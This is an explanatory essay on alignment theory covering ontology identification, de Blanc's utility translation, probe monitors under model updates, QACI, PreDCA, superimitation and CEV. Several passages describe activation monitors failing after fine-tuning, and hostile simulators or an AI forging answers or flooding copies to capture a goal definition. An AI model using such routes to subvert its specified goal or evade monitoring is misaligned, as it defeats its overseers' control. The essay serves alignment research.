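To make AIXI produce diamonds, its designers would have to replace the reward with a count of the diamonds in each predicted future. If AIXI sees the world through a webcam, each of its hypotheses is a program that predicts the webcam's next bits. The designers know what the program's output means, but not what anything inside it means. A 6 in its memory could be an atomic number, the brightness of a pixel or a step in some calculation. Two programs could make identical predictions while one stores the positions of atoms and the other stores waves, and a rule that finds diamonds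 in one would fail on the other. Arbital's extreme example is a program that simulates a universe, finds a superintelligent civilisation in it and gets that civilisation to predict the bits. To count diamonds there, a rule would have to find the concept of diamond in the civilisation's thoughts.

The designers do understand the webcam's bits, so they could reward AIXI for pictures of diamonds, but AIXI could then score highly by taking control of the webcam and showing it such pictures. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with any continuous utility function of the history of actions and percepts. This allows many more goals, but still not one that depends on how many diamonds actually exist, because two histories with the same actions and percepts get the same utility, however many diamonds are out of the webcam's view.

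Trained models can also predict well without the concepts people would expect them to have. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of gravitational force. The formula that best fitted its force predictions was nonsense, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. A utility function that mentioned "gravitational force" would have had nothing to refer to in this model.

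The model's design was partly responsible. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues noticed in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training data, and their model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited their model to the most recent positions, it represented Newtonian forces. Designers can therefore influence which concepts a model forms, at least when they already know which ones they want.

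### AIXI-atomic

A more drastic way to influence the concepts is to fix the language of every hypothesis in advance. Arbital imagines programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei, as in 1900. They build AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bound to. The agent works as follows:

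1. It gives every such universe a prior probability.
2. It calculates what its webcam would show in each universe, and lowers the probability of those that predict wrongly. (Arbital assumes that the agent already knows where its webcam is in each universe, which is a hard problem in itself.)
3. For each action it could take, it counts the type-6 objects in each universe that would be bound to exactly four other type-6 objects.
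4. It weights these counts by the universes' probabilities and takes the action with the highest total.

In a universe of classical atoms, this agent would make diamonds. But the real universe has nuclei and quantum fields, and once the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, no simple universe of classical atoms fits the data. The simplest hypothesis left is a universe of classical atoms containing a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. Under this hypothesis, the diamonds in our world are only data in the computer and contain no type-6 objects. The agent would therefore choose its actions for their effect on the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do, but there is little reason to expect it to make diamonds.

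Letting the agent believe in nuclear physics wouldn't help if its utility function still counted only type-6 objects. A universe governed by nuclear physics contains none, so the agent would fail in the same way as Soares's diamond-making system, whose choices depended only on the tiny chance that the old physics was right.

The goal of an agent like AIXI-atomic never becomes undefined, because its hypotheses and its utility function share a fixed ontology. An agent that replaces its world model, by contrast, may have a goal that has no meaning in the new one. But a fixed ontology doesn't ensure that AIXI-atomic makes real diamonds. A program with an undefined goal might at least stop with an error message, whereas AIXI-atomic, if its ontology is wrong, would keep pursuing its goal in an imaginary world, and nothing in its calculations would reveal the mistake.

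The programmers could make the fixed ontology broader. But if it covers every computable kind of physics, the hypotheses can again be arbitrary programs, which nobody can read. A narrow language is readable but may leave out the real world's physics. Arbital describes the hope of finding a language that is both general and readable, in which the best hypothesis would already contain a category for diamond. Work on "natural latents" aims to establish when different world models will share such categories.

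### Translating a utility function

Another approach is to let the agent replace its ontology and to translate its goal into the new one. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a method for this. Suppose that U gives a utility to every state in the old ontology. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state s, φ gives a probability φ(t | s) to each old state t. The new utility function is the composition U∘φ, which is an average of old utilities:

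(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t), summed over all old states t.

De Blanc's models have finitely many hidden states. A matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each percept in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. Besides the map φ from new states to old ones, he uses a map back, here called ψ, and wants the two models to simulate each other through these maps. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give about the same prediction as the new model, so ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The percepts should match too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁.

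He measures the mismatch between a true distribution p and an approximation q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the two are equal and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The best φ and ψ minimise

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

(This follows de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices.)

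His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four cells have utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A program searched for the best maps by making small improvements from random starting points. The best φ from ten runs was:

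| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The percepts determine how φ maps the ends. If φ mapped the new right end to old cell 3, the old model would predict that the agent sees neither end, and the divergence would be infinite. The three middle cells look alike, so they differ only in the effects of moving, and φ splits the central cell almost equally between the two old middle cells. The new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent should still stand at the right end. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, which also seems reasonable.

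Even here the translation is rough. An agent that steps right from the central cell always reaches cell 4. But a prediction that goes through the old model and back gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or 36%, and gives cell 5 about 50%. (The 0.715 is the probability in ψ that old cell 3 corresponds to new cell 4.)

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It isn't practical for large ontologies, and it doesn't cover continuous models, new sensors or time steps of different lengths. A deeper limit is that the search for φ uses only the models' predictions, not U, so it can't separate old states that behave alike but differ in value. Suppose a robot's old model contains two rooms that look and behave identically, and only one of them holds Ann's tax records. Swapping the rooms in φ leaves the divergence unchanged, so the search may choose the wrong mapping. Another limit is that U∘φ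 is an average of old utilities, so no newly discovered state can have a higher utility than the best old one.

The method also always returns an answer, even when it should report that the goal was based on a mistake. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) gives the example of a system that has to find the sister of someone who has no sister. A mapping would still give the system something to pursue.

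### Translation between learned representations

A realistic agent would not model everything as atoms. According to Arbital, it would probably think about an aeroplane's wings as wings and use atoms only for chemistry. The way it represents diamonds would then probably change long before it discovered any new physics. A language model's representations already change in a similar way when developers update it, and researchers have tested how this affects concepts.

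Researchers usually use linear probes to detect concepts in a language model. The model turns each text into a long list of numbers x, called activations. A probe for a concept such as "harmful request" calculates a score w·x + b, with weights w and an offset b fitted to labelled examples. The probe is a small formula whose variables are the activations of one particular model. A common measure of its quality is the AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

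Whether a probe still works after a model is updated depends heavily on the kind of update. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two models, froze the probes and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, lowered the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of tests. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps of further training.

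The information was usually still there in another form, and a map between the two representations could recover it. The same texts can go through both versions of a model, which gives pairs of activations and makes it easy to fit a map without any labels. This repaired all 111 of the failures on which Duan tried it, and it restored the probes in all nine of Dingeto's cases. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) moves probes between different models with a map from the new model's states to the old one's. If that map is Mx + c, the old probe gives the new state x a score of

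w·(Mx + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·x + constant.

This is de Blanc's U∘φ with a probe in place of the utility function U. The map φ is much easier to find here because the paired texts show which states correspond. In his corridor example, it has to be worked out from the structure of the models.

Some probes work on a successor model without translation. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes for unsafe requests to successors of four base models. The direction that separates safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027. On a second set, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. They were partly detecting the appearance of harm, much as an agent with a webcam can be rewarded for pictures of diamonds. Even a perfect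 translation of such a probe would carry this error into every later model.

Translation is less reliable for some concepts than for others. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026) found that probes moved between models did worse on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, partly because the labels were inconsistent with each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes how Gröger and colleagues tested how similar models' representations are. After they corrected for chance, the representations increasingly matched on which items are close neighbours, but most of the evidence for a common overall geometry disappeared.

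These results are encouraging for ordinary inputs, which supply the pairs used to fit the map. They are little evidence about situations new to both models, and an optimiser may well create some.

### Boundaries and values

Redrawing a concept in a new ontology also means deciding about cases that the old ontology couldn't describe. Once a diamond maximiser learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12, but it has two extra neutrons and is radioactive. The programmers of 1900 could not have had an opinion on this because they didn't know about neutrons. Arbital's definition includes carbon-14 by allowing any number of neutrons. De Blanc's method would probably map both kinds to the old "carbon atom" because they behave so similarly chemically, but somebody who planned to wear the diamonds might want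 to exclude carbon-14 because it is radioactive.

Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. A new definition of "person" might refer to brain regions and mental abilities. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and no recursive language (sentences built inside other sentences). Scientists could agree on all these facts and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter, so any threshold in the definition is partly a moral decision.

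This is a problem for any method meant to find the right boundary automatically. The Alignment Forum discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* considers a method that learns only from people's answers to objective questions. If finding the boundary requires an understanding of human values, it is unclear where the method would get that understanding. One reply is that it comes from assuming that a true boundary exists, but people would dispute that assumption in the case of chimpanzees.

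Arbital suggests separating the clear cases from the doubtful ones. A formula might count carbon-12 as "carbon", which everyone would accept, and leave carbon-14 for a person to decide. This would make the formal problem much smaller, but it requires a way to recognise doubtful cases and someone to decide them.

More detailed physics also can't settle cases that depend on context. Ann's instruction to clear the storeroom was first a pattern of sound and then a signal in a phone network, and it could have been ink on paper. These forms have almost nothing physical in common, while her joke about setting fire to the storeroom was physically very similar to an order. Pärnpuu treats changes of context and changes in the level of detail as separate parts of ontology identification, and expects them to need different methods.

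### Asking the programmers

An AI that is unsure how to apply its goal after a change of ontology could ask its programmers, but the same change may have broken its definition of "programmer". In Arbital's example, the definition requires programmers to be made of carbon atoms, and the AI can find only quantum fields. Defining the programmers as whoever sends messages through a certain keyboard avoids physics, but anyone could use the keyboard, including the AI, as with Ann's account. Arbital also considers defining them as the agents that caused the AI's code to exist, which requires formal definitions of "agent" and "cause".

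The AI also has to notice that it should ask. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for missing concepts. In its example, a traveller thinks the Earth is flat and expects that getting closer to the North Pole always means getting farther from the South Pole. But diving into the ocean reduces the distance to both poles, and the traveller has no concept of depth. Because both distances fall as depth increases, their links to depth imply a positive relation between them, which contradicts the negative one the traveller expects. The test detects such contradictions between the concepts people have supplied and the features a model has learned for itself. In simulations, it gave clearly higher scores for a round Earth than for a flat one. A high score could prompt an AI to consult someone, though it wouldn't show what the old concepts should now mean.

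A comment on Arbital's page objects that the problem arises only when goals are written by hand. Few people expect to build an advanced AI by specifying a model of the world and pointing to the diamonds in it. An AI that learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same process to learn what the word means under a new physical theory. People do this too, since they can still recognise their colleagues after learning about quantum fields.

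The objection is convincing about how an AI would understand the word. A language model that learns some new physics doesn't lose its concept of a programmer. But the part of the system that selects actions still has to use that concept, and the experiments with probes show that a fixed link to a model's internals can stop working even though the model still contains the information. The same commenter agrees that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem. According to Arbital, programmers may be able to avoid the difficulty in practice if the AI's representation changes slowly enough for them to check each update.

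## Picking out a particular human or message in a mathematical model of the world

AIXI's designers understand only the bits that go into and come out of its hypotheses. Some researchers have tried to define a person or a message using only such bits, taken from a record of the person's behaviour or a file on a known computer. They identify the person or message by where those bits appear in a mathematical model of the world. These definitions don't mention atoms, bodies or speech, so new physics can't make their terms meaningless.

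### The shortest program that behaves like Ann

Suppose a recorder stores everything Ann sees, hears, says and types at the office for a year. Call the inputs x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ and her responses y₁, y₂, ..., yₙ. The simplest definition of this kind is

Ann = the shortest program p such that p(x₁, ..., xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

To find out what Ann would say to a new question, someone adds the question to the recorded inputs and runs p.

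People aren't perfectly predictable, so a more forgiving version lets p give probabilities. It picks the program with the lowest total of

length of p + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | everything before yᵢ), summed over all i.

A program's penalty is 1 bit for a response to which it assigned a 50% probability, and 6.6 bits for one to which it assigned 1%.

The preference for short programs is meant to make the definition work beyond the record. A table of every recorded response also reproduces the record, but it has no entry for a new question. Suppose the table takes 8 billion bits, and a program with Ann's vocabulary, memories and habits takes 1 billion. The definition selects the program because it is shorter.

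The online discussion *What is paul-boxing?* concerns proposals of this sort by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In a reply evidently his own, he mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the boxed model of a person the "crypt". He also responds to the worry that minds are so fragile that a slightly wrong model of a brain would behave nothing like the person. He thinks this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a wrong model soon makes a prediction that contradicts the record.

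That answer deals with models that don't match the record. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described the more serious hazards, which come from programs that match the record perfectly.

### A program for the whole universe

The shortest program that reproduces Ann's record may not be a model of Ann. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, a program can simulate all of it and add directions for finding her. The bit counts in this comparison are invented:

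| Part of the program | Model of Ann alone | Universe plus location |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's vocabulary, memories and habits | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
| Laws of physics and starting state | 0 | 10,000 |
| Ann's place and time | 0 | 1,000 |
| How to read her inputs and responses from the physics | 0 | 50,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 61,000 |

The figure of 1,000 bits for place and time is realistic. The observable universe contains about 10^185 cubes one Planck length wide (about 10^−35 metres), and it is about 10^61 Planck times old. Specifying one cube at one moment therefore takes about 820 bits.

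The universe program predicts Ann well because it contains her, but finding it would teach us nothing about Ann in particular. It also has no obvious way to accept a new question. The universe itself produced every input in the record, so a program that ignores its inputs and replays history will match the record too. If someone asked this program whether the shelves count as contents, it would return whatever Ann said next on the real day. To give a relevant answer, it would have to write the new question into the simulated phone line. The instructions for doing so take extra bits without improving the match with the record.

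If physics involves chance, the universe program may also have to specify the random events that led to Ann, which would make it longer by an unknown amount.

Another possible repair is to penalize programs for running time. A mild penalty adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length. But a simulation of 10^120 steps then adds only log₂(10^120) ≈ 399 bits, so the universe program still easily has the lowest total. A harsh penalty, such as one bit per thousand steps, would rule out any simulated universe, but it would also rule out a detailed model of Ann. At 10^15 steps per simulated second, a year of her life takes about 3 × 10^22 steps and adds 3 × 10^19 bits, so the useless table of 8 billion bits would be preferred. Christiano concluded that changes to the measure of complexity might remove one hazard or another but don't seem to solve the problem in general.

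### Simulators that control the later answers

A program can also match the record because it contains somebody who is imitating Ann. For example, a civilisation in another simple universe, with far more computing power than ours, might work out that people on Earth plan to give a powerful AI whatever goal the definition's "Ann" recommends. It could simulate Ann, write her correct responses in a conspicuous place until the record ends, and then write answers that suit itself.

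The program "run that universe and read the conspicuous place" could be shorter than the honest universe program. With invented numbers again, specifying the other universe might take 10,000 bits. The conspicuous place might take 400, since the civilisation chose it to be easy to describe, and specifying which of the many records there to read might take 20,000. The total is 30,400 bits, less than half of the honest program's 61,000. Both programs reproduce the record exactly, so the record cannot be used to tell them apart.

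Alignment researchers call this an acausal attack, since the attackers have no physical contact with the people they influence. An AI that tries to work out what an exact definition implies would have to take such an attack into account, because the definition ranges over every program. The attack sounds far-fetched, and it requires a civilisation that exists in a simple universe, cares about ours and can predict what people here will do. It also matters much less for a neural network trained on Ann's emails, which is far too small to contain a universe.

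Christiano also describes a more ordinary hazard, in which an agent able to alter Ann's surroundings controls the results of the recording without her noticing. Ann could shape the results herself if she followed timeless decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every computation that predicts or copies it. She would then pick her recorded answers partly for their effect on the people who use the model.

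### QACI: replacing a question and reading the answer

In 2023 Leake and Persson, at the alignment research group Orthogonal, published QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), a definition that picks out a file instead of a person. Somebody saves a question on a computer, and later somebody saves an answer. The definition locates the question inside a mathematical model of the world, replaces it with a different question, and returns the answer that would have followed.

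Suppose Ann read a question in a file this morning about whether the phones were working, and saved a reply. QACI could replace that question with one about whether the wall shelves count as contents. Ann has never thought about the shelves, so her messages don't contain an answer, but QACI would return the reply she would have written.

In outline, the definition works like this:

1. It considers every universe that a universal quantum Turing machine can run. This is an idealised quantum computer that can carry out any quantum algorithm, so one of its possible inputs should produce our physics.
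2. It looks in each universe for two very large files, called observations. They might contain the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia, a language model and an explanation of QACI. People make one observation before the question exists and the other afterwards, before they start the AI.
3. It looks for the original question, which has to come earlier than the later observation.
4. It replaces the question with another of exactly the same length.
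5. It runs the altered universe forward and looks for an answer that carries a special signature.

When QACI sets an AI's goal, the new question is something like "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the right length. The definition treats the answer as a mathematical function that scores each action the AI could take. It then combines the scores from all the hypotheses, perhaps by averaging them, and the AI takes the action it guesses will score highest.

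Finding and replacing a file requires two programs. A reading program f splits the state of the world into the file q and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ. A writing program g puts them back together. The altered world is therefore

g(q′, τ), where f(world) = (q, τ) and q′ is the new question.

### What each weight is for

Without restrictions, f could have the whole question built in and "find" it anywhere, even in a rock. QACI therefore gives more weight to simple pairs of programs. If the question is a million bits long, a program that contains it needs about a million bits, whereas a description of how a certain laptop stores files might need 50,000. The separate searches can share such a description, so the definition counts its length only once.

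QACI also penalises computing time, because a short reading program could otherwise simulate a civilisation of its own and take the file from there, much as the shortest program for Ann could contain impostors. For the same reason, the signature on the answer comes from a function that would take too long for a reading program that works as intended to compute. The AI must not be able to compute it either, or it might forge answers. Leake and Persson suggest using a function that needs a quantum computer and confining the AI to ordinary computers, but they don't specify the function.

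Closeness in time protects against copies of the question. Suppose the question appears in 2026, and in 2040 a hostile AI fills its servers with a billion copies, each set up to lead to an answer the AI prefers. If every copy counted equally, the original would have about a billionth of the weight. For each pair of programs, QACI keeps only the closest states in time where the pair works, so the later copies don't count for any pair that can read the original. A pair that works only on the copies would still select them. The definition relies on such pairs being more complex or slower. An attacker would try to make them simpler and faster by storing the copies in a very convenient format.

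The weight of a moment can't fall too fast with time, or the present would have almost no weight. In the model, the weight is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps since the start. After 10^60 steps, it has fallen by a factor of 10^120, which is equivalent to adding about 400 bits to the program. If the weight halved at every step, the drop would be equivalent to adding 10^60 bits.

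A further weight favours replacements that leave the past mostly unchanged, so pairs of programs that change Ann's life history along with her question count for less. The altered world may still contain odd traces, such as a backup copy of the old question on another machine.

### Objections to QACI

These weights make capture by simulators harder but don't rule it out. A detailed simulation of the office would contain the same files in the same order, and its owners could alter what happens after the question changes. Leake and Persson consider having the answer rate whole futures instead of actions, so that the AI might disregard simulations in which it can't influence much. They aren't sure this would help. They also consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule that makes it harder to use one set of scores as a threat against another. This would limit the damage if simulators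 captured a minority of the hypotheses, but not if they captured most.

QACI's definition also assumes that a quantum computer can simulate the laws of physics. It is still much less restrictive than AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses contain only classical atoms, because it allows any physics that meets this condition and only needs to find files in it. But if no quantum computer can simulate the real laws exactly, the true universe isn't among the hypotheses. The definition would then have to rely on an approximation that contains the same files and people, which might not give the same answers.

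Nobody could ever run the calculation, since it covers every possible universe. The reply is that the AI only has to use the observations to make good guesses about the result, as a mathematician may have good reason to believe an unproved statement. This is partly reasonable, but a weak AI would guess badly, so the method may only work once the AI is already very powerful. People also couldn't check its guesses against the true scores.

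### PreDCA: finding the people who could have prevented the AI

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) in 2022. It starts from cause and effect rather than from a record or a file. According to the summary post *PreDCA*, the AI should pick policies (complete rules for what an agent does in every situation it could face) that maximise the user's utility function.

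An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have followed a policy under which the AI would never have existed. Ann is a precursor of her office system because she could have refused to install it, and so are the engineers who built it. PreDCA finds the precursors in each hypothesis about the universe, works out which are human, and combines their goals.

This gives a defence against simulators. If the AI is in a simulation, the simulators could have chosen not to run it, so they are precursors too. PreDCA discards any hypothesis in which some precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. The weak point is that this requires a classifier to recognise such precursors, and Kosoy didn't know how to build one.

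### Physicalist superimitation

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, set out a successor called physicalist superimitation, which she later renamed computational superimitation, or COSI. *Superimitation* means pursuing the same goals as somebody else, but much more effectively. For each hypothesis about the universe, the definition

1. finds all the agents;
2. finds the user among them, and discards the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one;
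3. infers the user's utility function.

The AI then picks the policy with the highest expected utility, measuring utility under each hypothesis by the goals of the user in that hypothesis. A more elaborate version also infers each possible user's beliefs and has the possible users bargain with each other.

Finding agents under this definition first requires determining which computations a universe is running. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, use a mathematical operation called the bridge transform to do this. Roughly, a universe runs a computation if a different result for the computation would have required a different physical state of the universe. Their hypotheses can describe physics in any terms, so the method doesn't assume atoms or even a particular kind of computer, but it does assume that a person is a computation, which some philosophers reject.

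The next step is to decide which computations are agents and what they want. Kosoy's proposed measure also searches over an agent's possible beliefs, but without those it amounts to

score of U = length of the shortest policy that does at least as well by U as the agent does − K(U),

where U is a candidate utility function. The best U has the highest score, and a high score means that the computation is strongly agent-like.

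Suppose Ann's full policy takes a billion bits to describe. The function "do exactly what Ann does" fits her behaviour, but it also takes about a billion bits, so it scores about zero. "Everything is equally good" takes almost no bits, but every policy satisfies it equally well, so it also scores about zero. A third function uses 200 million bits to describe her care for her business, her family and her tax records. If the shortest policy that serves those goals as well as she does takes 500 million bits, the score is the difference, 300 million bits. The measure therefore gives low scores both to goals that just copy her behaviour and to trivial ones.

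To identify the user, Kosoy imagines starting the AI in a room with one person. The person can see everything the AI outputs, and the AI watches the person through a camera. This creates a short causal loop that the AI shares with no other agent, provided the room is otherwise empty. Ann's office would be a poor place to do this because a colleague at the next desk could be in the same loop.

The AI infers the user's goals only from the time before it began to influence them, so it can't make its task easier by changing what they want.

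This goal doesn't contain a definition of "instruction". Ann's phone call is evidence about what she wants, and the AI would clear the storeroom only if doing so served her goals. This would be an advantage if she had given the instruction by mistake, but the AI could also ignore a deliberate instruction because it had inferred her goals wrongly.

### Can behaviour reveal what a person wants?

If Ann keeps putting off the storeroom, her behaviour alone doesn't show whether she is bad at planning or doesn't care about the storeroom. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't always help, because an absurd explanation can be as simple as a sensible one. For example, she might want the opposite of everything she seems to want and fail at it every time. Kosoy's score excludes this explanation, since almost any policy would serve those opposite goals better than hers does. It's less clear whether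 the score can separate ordinary mistakes from unusual preferences.

*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (2022) raises a similar worry about whole societies. People's biases may be so numerous and systematic that even a very good theory would wrongly classify some quirks of our civilisation as real values, with awful consequences.

Kosoy acknowledges that the method can presumably infer a person's goals exactly only if the person pursues them perfectly, in which case an AI has nothing to improve. For anyone else, the inference is inexact, and the errors might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability. She hopes to get around this by giving the AI more computing power than the user has. That would make the AI better at pursuing the inferred goals, but wouldn't by itself make the inference more accurate.

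Many people object that humans don't have utility functions. Kosoy replies that the sun's centre of mass isn't perfectly well defined either, since nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, yet astronomers use it without trouble. She adds that calling an AI "aligned" already presupposes that people have fairly definite values. The comparison with the sun is fair for values that are only slightly vague, but it is less reassuring where people have no settled view, because an optimiser may push the world towards those cases.

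### Simulators again, and forbidden dislikes

Superimitation needs its own answer to the problem of simulators, and Kosoy's answer is a conjecture about agreement between the AI's beliefs and Ann's. An agent like AIXI describes the world in terms of its own perceptions. A very influential AI of this kind might conclude that somebody is simulating its point of view, while Ann, who is less influential, has no reason to think the same about herself. Their beliefs would then differ, and the AI might do things that make no sense to her.

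A physicalist agent describes the world from no particular viewpoint. Anyone who simulates the AI in enough detail to fool it must also simulate Ann, because the AI observes her closely. Ann should therefore assign the same probability as the AI to being in that simulation. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents will reach similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. If so, the AI would act on beliefs that Ann would also hold if she had its evidence.

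One objection is that the simulators might need only a crude copy of Ann, too simple for the real Ann to recognise as herself. Kosoy answers that the copy would have to be good enough to fool the AI, and that the definition could include crude copies as users if necessary. The conjecture also requires Ann to reason like a physicalist agent, and Kosoy says it is unclear whether humans do.

Another problem came from the underlying theory's "monotonicity principle", under which an agent can never count the running of a computation as bad in itself. Most people, however, would object to a detailed simulation of somebody in agony. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this apparent conflict between the principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She has since added a note to her 2023 overview, in which she describes the problem as having a "seemingly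 satisfactory solution", and a post on a non-monotonic version of the theory followed in April 2025.

As with QACI, nobody could carry out the full calculation, but Kosoy stresses that it only specifies what the AI should maximise. Some learning algorithms get close to the best possible result without examining every hypothesis. She hopes for a similar algorithm here, but its details are unknown.

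### How far the work has gone

In 2023 Kosoy described superimitation as an informal model. She planned to turn it into a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, then make the assumptions more realistic step by step before building anything. One conjecture in her overview would have shown that, in an ideal case, a policy nearly determines the goals behind it. The conjecture turned out to be false as stated, though other versions may hold.

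Recent publications by Kosoy and her collaborators mostly concern the learning theory that the plan needs first. One studies learners that may give several answers and count as correct if at least one is right. Another proves limits on how much an agent loses while learning to make decisions when its models specify only a range of probabilities. A paper on predicting sequences followed in April 2026. None of these papers shows how to identify a user or infer a person's goals. Kosoy hopes to build a superintelligent AI on this design one day, but wants the theory to be much more developed first, and wants researchers to test it on scaled-down models.

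## Defining the intended outcome as what people would want on reflection

A definition that picks out the right person in a world model must still specify which of that person's wishes an AI should serve. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains the diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he has decided on box A.

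Ann could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the storeroom holds a crate labelled "old catalogues" that really contains her tax records.

| | Fred | Ann |
|---|---|---|
| What they asked for | Box A | An empty storeroom by Friday |
| What they wanted | The diamond | More space, without losing anything important |
| What they would ask for if they knew the facts | Box B | An empty storeroom, with that crate kept somewhere safe |

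Ann would agree with her entry in the last row as soon as someone told her about the crate. But knowing what people would ask for doesn't settle how to help them. Yudkowsky's options for Fred include advising him, opening both boxes, handing him box B, quietly moving the diamond into box A, and letting him learn from his mistake.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should start by acting on the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. This is roughly what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

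Knowing more covers cases like the diamond, and thinking faster covers plans a person would find and prefer after another week's thought. The clause about the people they wish they were is more ambitious. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts others. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve, and also that he believes hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

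Some questions are much further from a person's present views. If Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, he would need years of education before he could say what an AI's code should look like, and different possible Freds would write different code. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability *spread*. He uses *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred, and *muddle* for self-contradiction, as when a man would complain if he didn't get a banana but wouldn't want it once he had it.

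When the AI combines many people's volitions, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, there might be an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He soon had doubts about building these rules in from the start, because requiring compromise could make it very hard to replace them with better ones.

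CEV lists what a definition should achieve, but nobody could program it as it stands. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that turns knowledge of a person's brain into that person's volition "something complicated", and describes his measures as ad hoc. He hoped that programmers could write a rough first version, good enough for the AI to work out what procedure people would prefer and switch to it. If people's volitions proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely or call a programmer.

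### Christiano's 2012 definition

CEV is an example of what Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means defining a goal as whatever some process of reflection would conclude. *Indirect decision theory*, a page on Arbital, gives the general form:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to replace the words "idealised process" with mathematics. In outline, the definition works like this:

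1. It specifies a mathematical model of one person's brain, H, as a model that explains recordings of that brain. (This step has the same hazards as other attempts to define a person from a record.)
2. It connects H to T, an idealised computer with unlimited speed and memory. The standard mathematical definition of a computer is enough to specify T exactly.
3. It lets H think for as long as H likes and run any program. H might create pleasant surroundings, make copies of other people for company, and simulate whole societies to see how they turn out.
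4. It takes the number that H finally outputs as the utility, U.
5. The AI chooses the action for which it expects U to be highest.

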